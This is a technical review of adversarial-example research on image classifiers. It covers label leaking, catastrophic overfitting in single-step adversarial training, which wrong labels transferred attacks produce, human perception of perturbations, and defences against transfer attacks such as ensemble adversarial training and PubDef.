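The first network did better on attacked images than on clean ones. At 8/255, the attack corrected at least half of the network's mistakes on clean images.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label. In the three-pixel classifier from the beginning of the report, FGSM changes every "cat" picture by (−8, +8, −8) and every "dog" picture by (+8, −8, +8). That classifier is linear and cannot exploit the difference, but a deep network trained on such pictures could learn to tell the label from the pattern. In a real network the patterns vary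 from picture to picture, but those produced by a single step may still be regular enough to learn.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" counts a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example computed with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example computed without it. The adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014 leaked the most labels, 79 out of 10,000 test digits, at a perturbation budget of 0.3 of the brightness range. Attacked digits still caused more errors than clean ones at every budget the paper lists, which explains why nobody had noticed the leak.

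The effect disappears when the attack targets the least likely class, because the perturbation no longer depends on the true label. It also disappears under iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues presume that these produce more varied and less predictable perturbations. FGSM changes every colour value by the full budget, while an iterative attack can change each value by any amount up to the budget. An iterative attack on the correct label still uses that label, so its perturbations may still contain information about it, but a network trained on single-step attacks has not learned to use that information.

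Another comparison suggests how much of the apparent protection came from the leak. After 90,000 training steps, a network trained on FGSM examples computed with the true labels was 83.2% accurate under FGSM at 16/255. A network trained on FGSM examples computed with its own predicted labels was only 40.0% accurate, and one with no adversarial training was 36.7% accurate. Kurakin and colleagues advise against testing any defence with FGSM on the true label and suggest using the predicted label instead.

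### Changing what the attack maximises

Iterative attacks expose most of the weakness that single-step attacks miss, but the result can depend heavily on the attack's goal. Kurakin and colleagues used both of their iterative methods, the basic one and the one aimed at the least likely class, to attack the network trained on steps towards that class.

| Network and attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
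|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, basic iterative | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| Adversarially trained, iterative least likely class | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, basic iterative | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary, iterative least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

At 16/255, the defended network has 23.2% accuracy under the basic attack but 1.5% under the other, so testing with only the basic attack would overstate its robustness. The defence does not explain this gap, since the ordinary network has an even larger one.

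Kurakin and colleagues do not explain the difference. It is unlikely to be a general limit of attacks on the correct label, because Dong and colleagues' plain iterative attack fooled an ordinary Inception-v3 on every image with the same budget. The basic attack may have stalled on some images. Its results barely improve beyond 4/255, and at 16/255 the defended network ranked the correct label first for 23.2% of images and in its top five for only 26.8%, so the attack usually either pushed the label out of the top five or failed to move it from first place.

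A vanishing gradient can cause such a stall, as it did with defensive distillation, because the factor p − y is close to zero when the network is very confident in the correct answer. If the attack targets an unlikely class instead, the factor for that class starts near −1 and moves toward zero only as the attack succeeds. Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where PGD was ineffective because nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing all the class scores by a constant, which does not change the predicted labels, gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of robustness.

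They also proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

With scores of 10 for cat, 8 for dog and 5 for fox, a cat picture has a DLR loss of −2/5, or −0.4. If every score is 100 times larger, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, but the DLR loss is still −0.4. Across the defended models tested, the most successful fixed PGD setting reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with the usual loss and 50.47% with DLR.

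This was probably not the whole problem for Kurakin and colleagues, because their networks used label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence. Carlini and colleagues give a more general reason to try both untargeted and targeted attacks, which is that lowering the correct class's score and raising another's are not exact inverses. An untargeted attack is easier in theory, but in practice targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes finds more adversarial examples.

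### Models that resist only the full step

Single-step training can also produce a network that classifies an image correctly after the full attack step but incorrectly after a shorter one. Kurakin and colleagues saw a version of this in 2016, when a network trained with a fixed budget became robust only to that budget. They then drew a random budget for each image, but as the table above shows, this did not protect the network against iterative attacks.

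Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that the failure can be sudden. During FGSM training, accuracy under PGD can fall to zero within a couple of epochs while accuracy under FGSM keeps improving, which they named catastrophic overfitting. The table shows how networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 performed under white-box PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts.

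| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

PGD training took about 69 minutes and the FGSM versions took about 12 or less, so FGSM training is attractive if it can avoid the collapse. Measuring accuracy under a short PGD attack on one batch after each epoch is enough to detect the collapse. Wong and colleagues found that, in the collapsed networks, PGD's perturbations tended to lie well inside the allowed range instead of near its edge.

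Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, measured this along the FGSM direction. They took the pictures that the network labels correctly both when clean and after the full step, and calculated the share that it mislabels somewhere in between, at

x + k · ε · sign(∇ₓL), for some k between 0 and 1

They call this share "distortion", and they estimated it by testing 100 points per picture. If a picture has wrong labels only between 2/255 and 6/255, FGSM succeeds with a budget of 4/255 and fails with 8/255. The network never trains on the points in between, so a region of wrong labels can form there.

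In one run, distortion appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy under PGD collapsed. It disappeared between about epochs 45 and 72, and the network recovered. It then returned, and the network never regained its robustness. Distortion stayed at zero throughout PGD training.

Their remedy checks several evenly spaced points along each single-step perturbation and trains on the one closest to the original image that the network gets wrong. This prevented the collapse, but giving every image the same smaller perturbation limit did not, even when that limit matched the average perturbation size of the successful method.

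### Why the collapse happens

Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM examples are too uniform, because each colour value moves by the full budget or not at all. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) concludes instead that diversity among the examples is not crucial, because a modified form of PGD training reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for the standard form. It argues that a random start helps by shortening the average perturbation, which makes a linear approximation of the loss more accurate.

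The step sizes in Wong and colleagues' table fit this explanation well. If each value starts at a random point within the budget, moves by the step size and is then clipped, the root-mean-square perturbation is about 82% of FGSM's with a step of 8/255 and about 89% with a step of 10/255. A step of 16/255, the setting that collapsed, always reaches the edge of the budget, so its perturbation is as long as FGSM's.

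The same 2020 paper found that a random start still fails at larger budgets, and *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it only delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) compared networks trained on different subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that images with large gradients were the first to trigger the collapse as the step size grew.

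*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) confirmed that small perturbations become more effective than large ones after the collapse, and suggested that a new decision boundary forms around the perturbed points. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found the same distorted intervals and avoided them by keeping the loss closer to linear. Both papers describe the collapsed network well, but neither establishes what starts the collapse. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) still described the mechanism as inadequately explained, although several more remedies had appeared by then.

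### What happens with transferred examples

Of these researchers, only Kim and colleagues tested catastrophic overfitting with a transfer attack. They generated adversarial examples by running 50-step PGD on an ordinary Wide-ResNet, then tested their CIFAR-10 models on them. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

| Training | Clean | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
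|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start (collapsed) | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 80.8% |
| PGD with seven steps | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 83.8% |
| Kim and colleagues' remedy, four points | 87.8% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 87.0% |

The collapsed model had almost no accuracy under white-box PGD but lost less than four points of accuracy under the transfer attack. The regions it misclassifies seem to lie mostly in directions that an ordinary substitute does not find. Transfer attacks often expose gradient masking, but this one would have missed the collapse. An adversarially trained substitute might have done better, because such substitutes are much more effective against robust targets.

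FGSM also raised the collapsed model's accuracy by more than ten points, and on Tiny-ImageNet from 26.2% to 49.0%. When Kim and colleagues attacked only the CIFAR-10 pictures that the model already labelled correctly, its accuracy stayed at 84.4%, so the whole increase came from the attack correcting mistakes. This looks like label leaking, although they did not check by repeating the attack without the true label. The transferred examples produced no such increase, but they came from an iterative attack, which removes label leaking anyway.

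Kurakin and colleagues measured label leaking only on examples computed on the trained network itself. A substitute's FGSM perturbation also depends on the true label, but its pattern follows the substitute's gradient, so the target may not recognise it. Kurakin and colleagues also compared the two iterative goals on defended networks only under white-box attack. For transfer between undefended networks, the rates given earlier reverse the white-box ranking of the two goals.

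Sanyal and colleagues reported final accuracies on transferred examples but did not track labels step by step. Under 20 steps of white-box PGD, their low-rank ResNet-50 was 78.5% accurate at a budget of 8/255 and 76.6% accurate at 20/255. On examples transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50, its accuracy fell from 56.8% to 20.6% over the same increase in budget. Transferred examples were also more effective after 20 steps than after 7 at every budget. These averages show no reversal, though individual images may still have regained their original labels. The lower accuracy on transferred examples also shows that the white-box attack was failing on this model.

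A transfer attacker cannot fix a reversal on the target by keeping the best image, because identifying that image would require querying the target at each step. The attacker can only choose by the substitute's response. Stopping at the first image that fools the substitute works poorly, since examples just past the substitute's decision boundary rarely transfer.

AutoAttack has a related problem. Pintor and colleagues point out that it returns the original picture whenever it fails to fool the substitute. The target is then tested on an unaltered picture, even though one of the failed attempts might have fooled it. This matters most when the substitute is robust, because AutoAttack then fails on many pictures. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack was already among the stronger attacks from defended substitutes. If they used the standard version, those results may understate how well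 it transfers.

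## Which wrong answer a defended model gives

Most of the success rates so far count any wrong label, so mistaking one breed of terrier for another counts the same as mistaking a terrier for a traffic light. The specific wrong label shows how much the substitute and target have in common, and sometimes whether the target's answer was unreasonable. The most detailed studies of these labels used undefended models, so their results serve as a baseline for robust ones.

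### Same mistake, different mistake, no mistake

In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) altered pictures that both the substitute and the target label correctly, and kept the adversarial examples that fool the substitute. If the substitute labels an altered picture of a cat "dog", the target can make the same mistake ("dog"), make a different mistake ("frog"), or still answer "cat". The transfer success rate is the share of same mistakes plus the share of different mistakes.

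The tests used single-step and ten-step attacks on three ten-class datasets: Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which has somewhat larger photographs. In most of their errors, the targets gave the same wrong label as the substitute, whereas wrong labels picked at random would have matched only one time in nine. The share of matching errors was also closely correlated with the transfer success rate (above 0.99), partly because matching errors make up most of that rate.

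Even nearly identical models sometimes made different mistakes. On STL-10, targeted single-step examples caused two networks with the same design and starting parameters to make different mistakes about 20% of the time. Larger perturbations caused both networks to make the same mistake more often, but did not reduce the share of different mistakes.

Waseda and colleagues give exact counts for a targeted attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with ResNet-18 as the substitute and VGG-16 as the target. They then repeated the attack with DenseNet-121 as an additional substitute.

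| Outcome | ResNet-18 alone | With DenseNet-121 added |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 correct | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Different mistake | 250 | 216 |
| Same mistake | 426 | 842 |

Adding a second substitute doubled the number of same mistakes VGG-16 made and raised their share of its errors from 63% to 80%. This result is more convincing than the drop in different mistakes from 250 to 216, which Waseda and colleagues also point to, because the attack using two substitutes fooled ResNet-18 much less often. Among the examples that did fool ResNet-18, the share of different mistakes rose from 5.5% to 7.2%.

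### Features that models weigh differently

Ilyas and colleagues' account of shared fragile features easily explains why two models give the same wrong answer. Waseda and colleagues extend it to different wrong answers by proposing that an altered picture can contain features of several wrong classes, which models weight differently. In an invented example, an attack on a cat picture adds 3 units of "dog" features and 2 units of "frog" features. Model A multiplies the dog features by 2 and the frog features by 1, so "dog" scores 6 and "frog" scores 2. Model B multiplies the dog features by 1 and the frog features by 2, so "dog" scores 3 and "frog" scores 4. If "cat" scores 3.5 on both models, A answers "dog" and B answers "frog".

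To test this, they built pictures that push two models towards two different wrong labels, y₁ and y₂, by minimising

L(F₁, x′, y₁) + L(F₂, x′, y₂)

On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, over 90% of the pictures fooled both models as intended. The researchers then trained new networks on these pictures, labelling each picture with y₁ in one version and y₂ in the other, and tested them on ordinary pictures. When the attacked models were two ResNet-18s, the new networks reached 50% to 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with either set of labels, compared with 10% for guessing. A single picture can therefore contain predictive features of two wrong classes.

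One result fits less well. When the attacked models were a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, a new ResNet-18 trained on the labels meant for VGG-16 reached only 10.2% accuracy. This is practically the same as guessing, although Waseda and colleagues count it as above chance. The experiment also shows only that such pictures can exist, since the attack was designed to produce them. Because the labels were random, Goh's objection about traces of robust features applies here too.

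A proof in the supplement to the published version of *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023) shows how much the weights can matter. Two classifiers use the same 1,000 weak clues to tell two classes apart. The first gives the clues weights rising from 1 to 1,000, and the second uses the same weights in reverse order. Both are over 99% accurate on clean inputs, but an attacker who reverses the first 500 clues leaves the first classifier over 90% accurate and the second under 10%.

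The supplement also covers a dataset of 100 aircraft types, where random errors would match about 1% of the time. Under targeted attacks from ResNet-18, between 6.0% and 9.8% of VGG-16's errors matched the substitute's. The share was much higher under untargeted attacks. When an untargeted single-step example led the two models to different wrong answers, those answers tended to be aircraft from the same manufacturer. Counting only exact matches therefore understates how similar the models' errors are.

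### Close relatives of the true class

ImageNet has many closely related classes, including well over a hundred kinds of dog. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) examined 289,244 adversarial examples that had transferred between seven undefended models, two of them vision transformers. The study used only pictures that all seven models labelled correctly when clean.

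In 71.1% of cases, the new label was already among the target's five most likely labels for the clean picture. The most likely label was the correct one, so only four of the 999 wrong labels could count towards this figure. In 59.6% of cases, the new label was the second or third most likely.

The researchers also used ImageNet's class hierarchy to check how often the new label belonged to the same broad group as the true one. The last column of the table shows the rate expected if the wrong labels were random.

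| Collection | Classes in it | New label in the same collection | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% |

Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that in many successful attacks on ImageNet, the model confuses the correct class with a plausible alternative. Their method probably favours such confusions, because they checked each picture at every step and stopped the attack once the picture had become adversarial, which is likely to happen first with the nearest wrong classes. Their PGD attack had a budget of 38/255, more than twice the usual one, so small perturbations cannot explain why the wrong labels stayed so close to the correct ones.

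The wrong label can also name a class that has visual patterns similar to the original's but a very different meaning. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) gives two examples from DeepFool attacks on GoogLeNet. In both, the new label had already ranked second before the attack. In general, though, the highest-ranked labels were similar in both appearance and meaning.

### Why targeted attacks transfer less often

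A targeted attack fails whenever the target model gives a wrong label other than the one the attacker chose. In the invented example above, an attacker who wanted "dog" would succeed on model A but get "frog" from model B. A label chosen at random has a 0.4% chance of being one of the four wrong labels that account for most of the errors in Ozbulak and colleagues' study.

Liu and colleagues measured the difference in 2016 on 100 ImageNet pictures, choosing target labels far in meaning from the true ones. With a single substitute, untargeted examples fooled the other models 61% to 95% of the time, but targeted ones produced the chosen label only 0% to 4% of the time. Increasing the distortion did not help. Crafting each example on four models at once raised the rate on the fifth model considerably:

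| Model left out | Chosen label |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 46% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% |
| ResNet-152 | 38% |
| VGG-16 | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% |

The three ResNets were the easiest targets, and each had two close relatives among the substitutes.

Liu and colleagues also submitted targeted examples to Clarifai's commercial service, which used its own set of labels. They judged by eye that 57% of the examples made on VGG-16, and 76% of those made on four models, received labels unrelated to the true class. Only 2% and 18%, respectively, received labels close to the target. Targeted examples that fail to produce the target label therefore often still cause a misclassification.

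Targeted transfer between ordinary models is no longer rare at large budgets. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, L2T's rate of producing the chosen label ranged from 41.5% on ViT to 93.6% on Visformer, another transformer. Slightly robust substitutes also help, according to *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, because their examples transfer a broader range of features. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) combined an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and achieved targeted success rates of 26.5% to 91.1% on four undefended models. An older attack using the same two substitutes never exceeded 4.3%.

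The success of a targeted attack depends on which label the attacker chooses. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP as the substitute to attack seven CIFAR-100 classifiers. Its average success was 93.6% when the chosen label was "bicycle" but only 40.5% for "road". The paper suggests that models recognise some classes by colours or broad patterns that a small perturbation cannot easily imitate. Success also varied with the type of target model. Attacks using "road" succeeded 14.6% of the time on a ResNet and 93.1% on a ViT.

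Against the benchmark's adversarially trained model, L2T produced the chosen label only 0.2% of the time, and every other attack except OPS did so at most 0.3% of the time. OPS has a listed rate of 45.2%, but its figures for defended models probably count any wrong label, since it reached only 13.0% to 34.3% on the seven undefended targets. L2T succeeded 86.8% of the time against HGD, the cleaning system.

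The adversarially trained model makes some errors even without an attack, and these inflate its untargeted success rates. Such errors rarely match a label chosen in advance, so the targeted rates show more clearly how little the adversarial examples control a robust model's answer.

### The errors of robust models

When a white-box attack fools a robust model, the model usually picks a class similar to the right one. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) recorded which classes robust models confuse on six datasets. The models mostly confused similar classes, and did so in both directions. In pictures of house numbers, for example, they mistook 6 for 8 and 8 for 6. They seldom confused classes from different broad groups.

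*Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) found the same with targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. It used 20-step PGD at 8/255 to push images of each class towards each of the other nine. Turning one animal into another was easier than turning an animal into a vehicle, and the difference was largest for the robust model. Paiton and colleagues sometimes found a wider variety of wrong classes near pictures after adversarial training. The two results are compatible because CIFAR-10 has six animal classes, so a picture of an animal has five wrong classes that are also animals.

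Robust models may therefore often make the same mistake because each class closely resembles only a few others. Two models that both label an altered cat "dog" may be responding to different features. None of these studies counted how often examples transferred between robust models cause the same mistake and how often they cause different ones. A useful count would have to correct for how often models confuse each pair of classes in general.

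In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) ran iterative attacks with large budgets on ordinary and adversarially trained models. The changes looked like noise on the ordinary models, but on the robust models the altered pictures took on visible characteristics of another class and could look like examples of it. This fits the idea that attacks on robust models have to change broad patterns, which people also use to recognise images.

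### Do people see the other class too?

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether adversarial examples could transfer from classifiers to people. They crafted targeted examples on ten ordinary ImageNet networks at once, adding a layer to each network that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. Most perturbations had a size of 32/255. People could notice them, but the researchers judged that someone with unlimited time could still recognise the object.

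The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then a rapid series of random patterns to interrupt further processing. They then chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The short exposure made the task hard enough for small effects to show up in their accuracy.

The researchers used two controls to help identify the cause of any errors. In one, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept its size and general texture, so if it caused fewer errors than the original, image damage alone could not explain the errors. In the other, they altered a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, towards one of the two available answers. Neither answer was correct, so the participants' choices showed whether the perturbation steered them towards the targeted one.

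Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the examples influenced people's choices. The result applies to brief glimpses, large perturbations and a choice between two answers. It does not show that someone looking at the picture normally would mistake a cat for a dog.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, that perturbations made to fool neural networks also bias people's choices when the images are shown for longer. The effect was a bias in forced choices, which is much weaker than mistaken identification.

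In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found that small perturbations made on robust networks strongly changed which object people reported seeing, and could steer their reports towards a chosen class. Perturbations of similar size made on ordinary networks had little effect. This is good evidence that the resemblance Tsipras and colleagues saw in their pictures is real, and that robust models and people share some of the features that determine their answers.

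### When the new answer is still an error

Elsayed and colleagues point out that an adversarial example is defined by a mistake, not by a difference from human judgement. The two are easy to separate for some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, because the correct answer doesn't depend on what people think. An altered photograph no longer shows a real scene, so it has no correct answer independent of human judgement. Like most researchers, Elsayed and colleagues assume that a small perturbation leaves the true class unchanged, and they use the label that people gave to the unaltered photograph.

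That assumption is reasonable if people with enough time to look still give the original label. It becomes doubtful when a large perturbation, made by attacking a robust model, visibly adds parts of another animal to the picture. If most people now see a dog, a model that labels the picture "dog" is correct, and counting that label as a failure understates the model's robustness.

A model's answer can also count as wrong when the original label is debatable. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) collected pictures that all its models labelled correctly when clean and gave the same wrong label when attacked. These included a golf cart and an ambulance, both labelled "car" in the dataset, which the models classified as trucks, and a ship in the air that they classified as a plane.

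Some errors matter more than others. Ozbulak and colleagues contrast confusing two brown dog breeds with misreading a road sign and causing an accident. If attacks on their canine pictures counted as successful only when the model gave a non-canine label, 84.6% of the successes would be removed. This criterion would be sensible for a system that only needs to detect dogs, but not for one that has to tell breeds apart.

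Human testing could also help explain the high transfer rates from robust substitutes at 16/255. Researchers could show people the altered pictures without a time limit and add Elsayed and colleagues' upside-down perturbations as a control. If the upside-down perturbations fooled the target models just as often, general damage to the pictures would be the more likely explanation.

### Right answers on unrecognisable pictures

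An attack can also do the opposite and leave the model's answer unchanged while making the picture unrecognisable. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, do this by reversing the usual step:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₙ, y))

Each step lowers the loss for the correct label, so the model becomes more confident in it. The method does not project the picture back toward the original, because the aim is to move far away from it. The resulting pictures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the attacked model still gives the original label and the change is large.

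The researchers used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four undefended networks. They ran the attack for 250 steps with a stated perturbation size of 80/255. The table gives the range over four versions of the attack, two of which use momentum.

| Attacked model | Keeps the original label | Highest rate for any other model |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 64.8–91.7% | 0.9% |
| Inception-v4 | 81.5–94.4% | 3.8% |
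| ResNet-152 | 79.6–88.9% | 2.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 43.5–78.1% | 1.7% |

The attacked models' average confidence was also high, between 66.9% and 95.8%. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the main outlines were still visible and Inception-v3 recognised nearly every picture. By 40/255, the pictures were badly blurred. As the size grew, the other models' accuracy fell below 5%, while Inception-v3 still recognised most of the pictures made on it.

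This looks like an extreme form of the overfitting seen in iterative attacks. The steps add patterns that one network associates with the correct class and destroy much of what other networks need to recognise that class. But a change this large could make a picture unrecognisable to almost any other network, so the other models' failures need no special explanation. Random noise of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

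The size of the change is also uncertain. The reported distortion scores imply a root-mean-square change of about 110 to 128 steps on the 255-step scale, which is impossible if no value moved by more than 80 steps. Nie and colleagues used examples and similarity scores to judge how recognisable the pictures were, and did not test people.

Nie and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use such pictures to pass as an authorised user in a face recognition system, or to hide a picture that only one network can read. Both uses would require access to that particular network, since the pictures rarely work on another. Robust models might behave differently. If their gradients follow features that people can see, steps that raise confidence in "cat" should make a picture look more like a cat, which would make it harder to produce an unrecognisable picture. Nie and colleagues did not test any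 robust models.

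## Defences aimed at transfer itself

Adversarial training protects a model even against an attacker who knows its parameters, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean images by several percentage points. An owner who keeps the parameters secret and limits queries may not need that much protection. Several defences are therefore designed to stop only the examples that attackers craft on other models, and so keep more of the clean accuracy.

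### Training on examples from fixed models

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* takes some of its training examples from other networks to prevent the gradient masking that single-step adversarial training tends to cause. In each batch, the trainer replaces half the images with single-step adversarial examples generated from either the network being trained or one of several ordinary networks with fixed parameters.

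The table gives error rates on ImageNet with a budget of 16/256. The last column shows the worst of 20 transferred attacks, which were made on three networks not used in training, both individually and together.

| Network and training | Clean | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Inception-v3, single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 40.8% |
| Inception-v3, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 34.0% |
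| Inception-v3, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, single-step adversarial | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 27.0% |

The method lowered the worst transferred error rate by 17 to 18 points but also lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 points. It gave no extra protection against white-box iterative attacks.

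The Inception-ResNet-v2 also came first among 70 defences in the opening round of a 2017 competition, where attackers could not query the models. It averaged 95.3% accuracy on deliberately easy images. The researchers then published the model, so attackers could target it directly. The eventual winner, which cleaned images before classifying them, also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. An entry that randomly altered images before passing them to the published network never fell below 53.6%, so a ranking by worst case would have been quite different.

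The paper's transfer tests predate momentum attacks, and the strongest transferred attack in them was FGSM, because plain iterative attacks overfit the substitute. Dong and colleagues then reported that networks trained this way were vulnerable to momentum attacks on several substitutes at once. Zeng and colleagues' measurements suggest that the defence helped by increasing the distance to the decision boundary, but that their better attack direction made up for most of the increase. This is consistent with the paper's theorem, which limits the error only under future attacks that are not much stronger than those used in training.

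### Training against public models

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) considers a narrower threat, in which the attacker can download any public model for the task and run any known attack on it, but cannot train or fine-tune a network or query the target many times. The attacker therefore has a finite list of options, each pairing one substitute model with one attack method.

They first let the defender train four CIFAR-10 models, each against PGD examples from a different public model, and choose among them at random. When both sides choose their probabilities as well as possible, accuracy is 73.0%. A single model trained on all four kinds of example did much better, with over 90% accuracy against each. PubDef therefore trains one model:

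min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ πᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, y) ]

Here xᵢ is the version of image x that the i-th attack produces, and πᵢ is the weight of that attack. The simplest variant draws one attack at random at each training step. The adversarial examples do not depend on the model being trained, so the trainer can compute them once in advance. The researchers estimate that 50 epochs then take about half as long as ordinary adversarial training.

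Sitawarin and colleagues found that they could train on a few public models instead of all of them. They sort the models into four groups by training method: normal, adversarial with an ℓ∞ budget, adversarial with an ℓ2 budget, and training for robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur. They use one model from each group, or from three groups where no public ℓ2 models exist, swapping in another model from the same group if it does more damage. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the ℓ2 model lowered accuracy under the worst attack from 88.6% to 60.1%, and leaving out the corruption model lowered it to 56.9%. Using all 24 public models instead of four added only about one point.

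The table shows accuracy on clean images and under the worst of 264 attacks (24 public models and 11 methods).

| Dataset | Undefended, clean | PubDef, clean | PubDef, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 96.1% | 88.6% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% | 78.6% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 36.2% |

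The comparison looks uneven on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On both, the adversarially trained baseline seems to be one of the public models the attacker can use, so its worst "transfer" attack was probably a white-box attack on itself. That is a fair test for an owner who deploys a downloaded model, but not for one who trains a robust model privately. The CIFAR-10 baseline is not one of those public models, and PubDef still leads it by about 20 points.

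PubDef was trained only on PGD examples from three or four models, yet attacks other than PGD lowered its accuracy by only 1.7 points more on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 points more on ImageNet. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred perturbations occupy only a few dimensions. Their measurements support this for robust substitutes, whose perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 to 0.24 within a group. For ordinary substitutes the average was only 0.04, so the idea does not explain why PubDef also resists attacks from them.

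An attacker outside the assumed threat can defeat the defence easily. White-box PGD reduces its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, the query-based Square attack reduces it to 8.8% after 1,000 queries, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. Adding random noise to every input raises accuracy under the Square attack to 79.8%, but lowers clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%. Sitawarin and colleagues also concede that a determined attacker could train a private substitute. Because the method and its source models are public, that substitute could itself be a PubDef model, which the paper does not test.

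### Models with different boundaries

A defender can also try to make the models' gradients point in different directions. Two earlier defences, TRS and DVERGE, do this within a group of networks that classify each image together. TRS penalises gradients that are similar or large, while DVERGE trains each network on adversarial examples from the others. In Sitawarin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, TRS was 30.1% accurate under the worst attack and DVERGE 33.4%. Adding adversarial training raised these figures to 66.7% and 59.6%, but a single adversarially trained network reached 68.8%.

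This is probably because these methods make the networks differ from one another, but not necessarily from the attacker's substitute. Sitawarin and colleagues also tried pushing one network's gradients away from those of the public models. That network kept 49.9% accuracy under attack and 86.1% on clean images, both far below PubDef's results.

In *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries*, Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022) use a second network only as a detector. The main network classifies the image, and the system rejects the image if the detector disagrees. They propose two ways to give the detector a different decision boundary. The first is to cut every image into four or nine overlapping blocks, rearrange them in a fixed order, and train the detector on the result. The second is to find the parameters that matter most in the main network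 and hold the same parameters at zero while training the detector.

An attack now succeeds only if both networks give the same wrong label. With PGD on the main network and a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255), this happened 27.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 with the nine-block detector and 34.4% with the second kind. When the detector was simply another network trained from a different random start, the rate was 37.8%. Shuffling therefore lowered the rate by at most ten points on CIFAR-10, but the gap was wider on CIFAR-100 (16.9% against 48.3%).

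The main network's accuracy does not change, but the high rate of false alarms is a serious drawback. Across both methods, the detectors flagged 17% to 41% of clean CIFAR images. The main network would have mislabelled some of those anyway, but it mislabels only about 8% of CIFAR-10 images.

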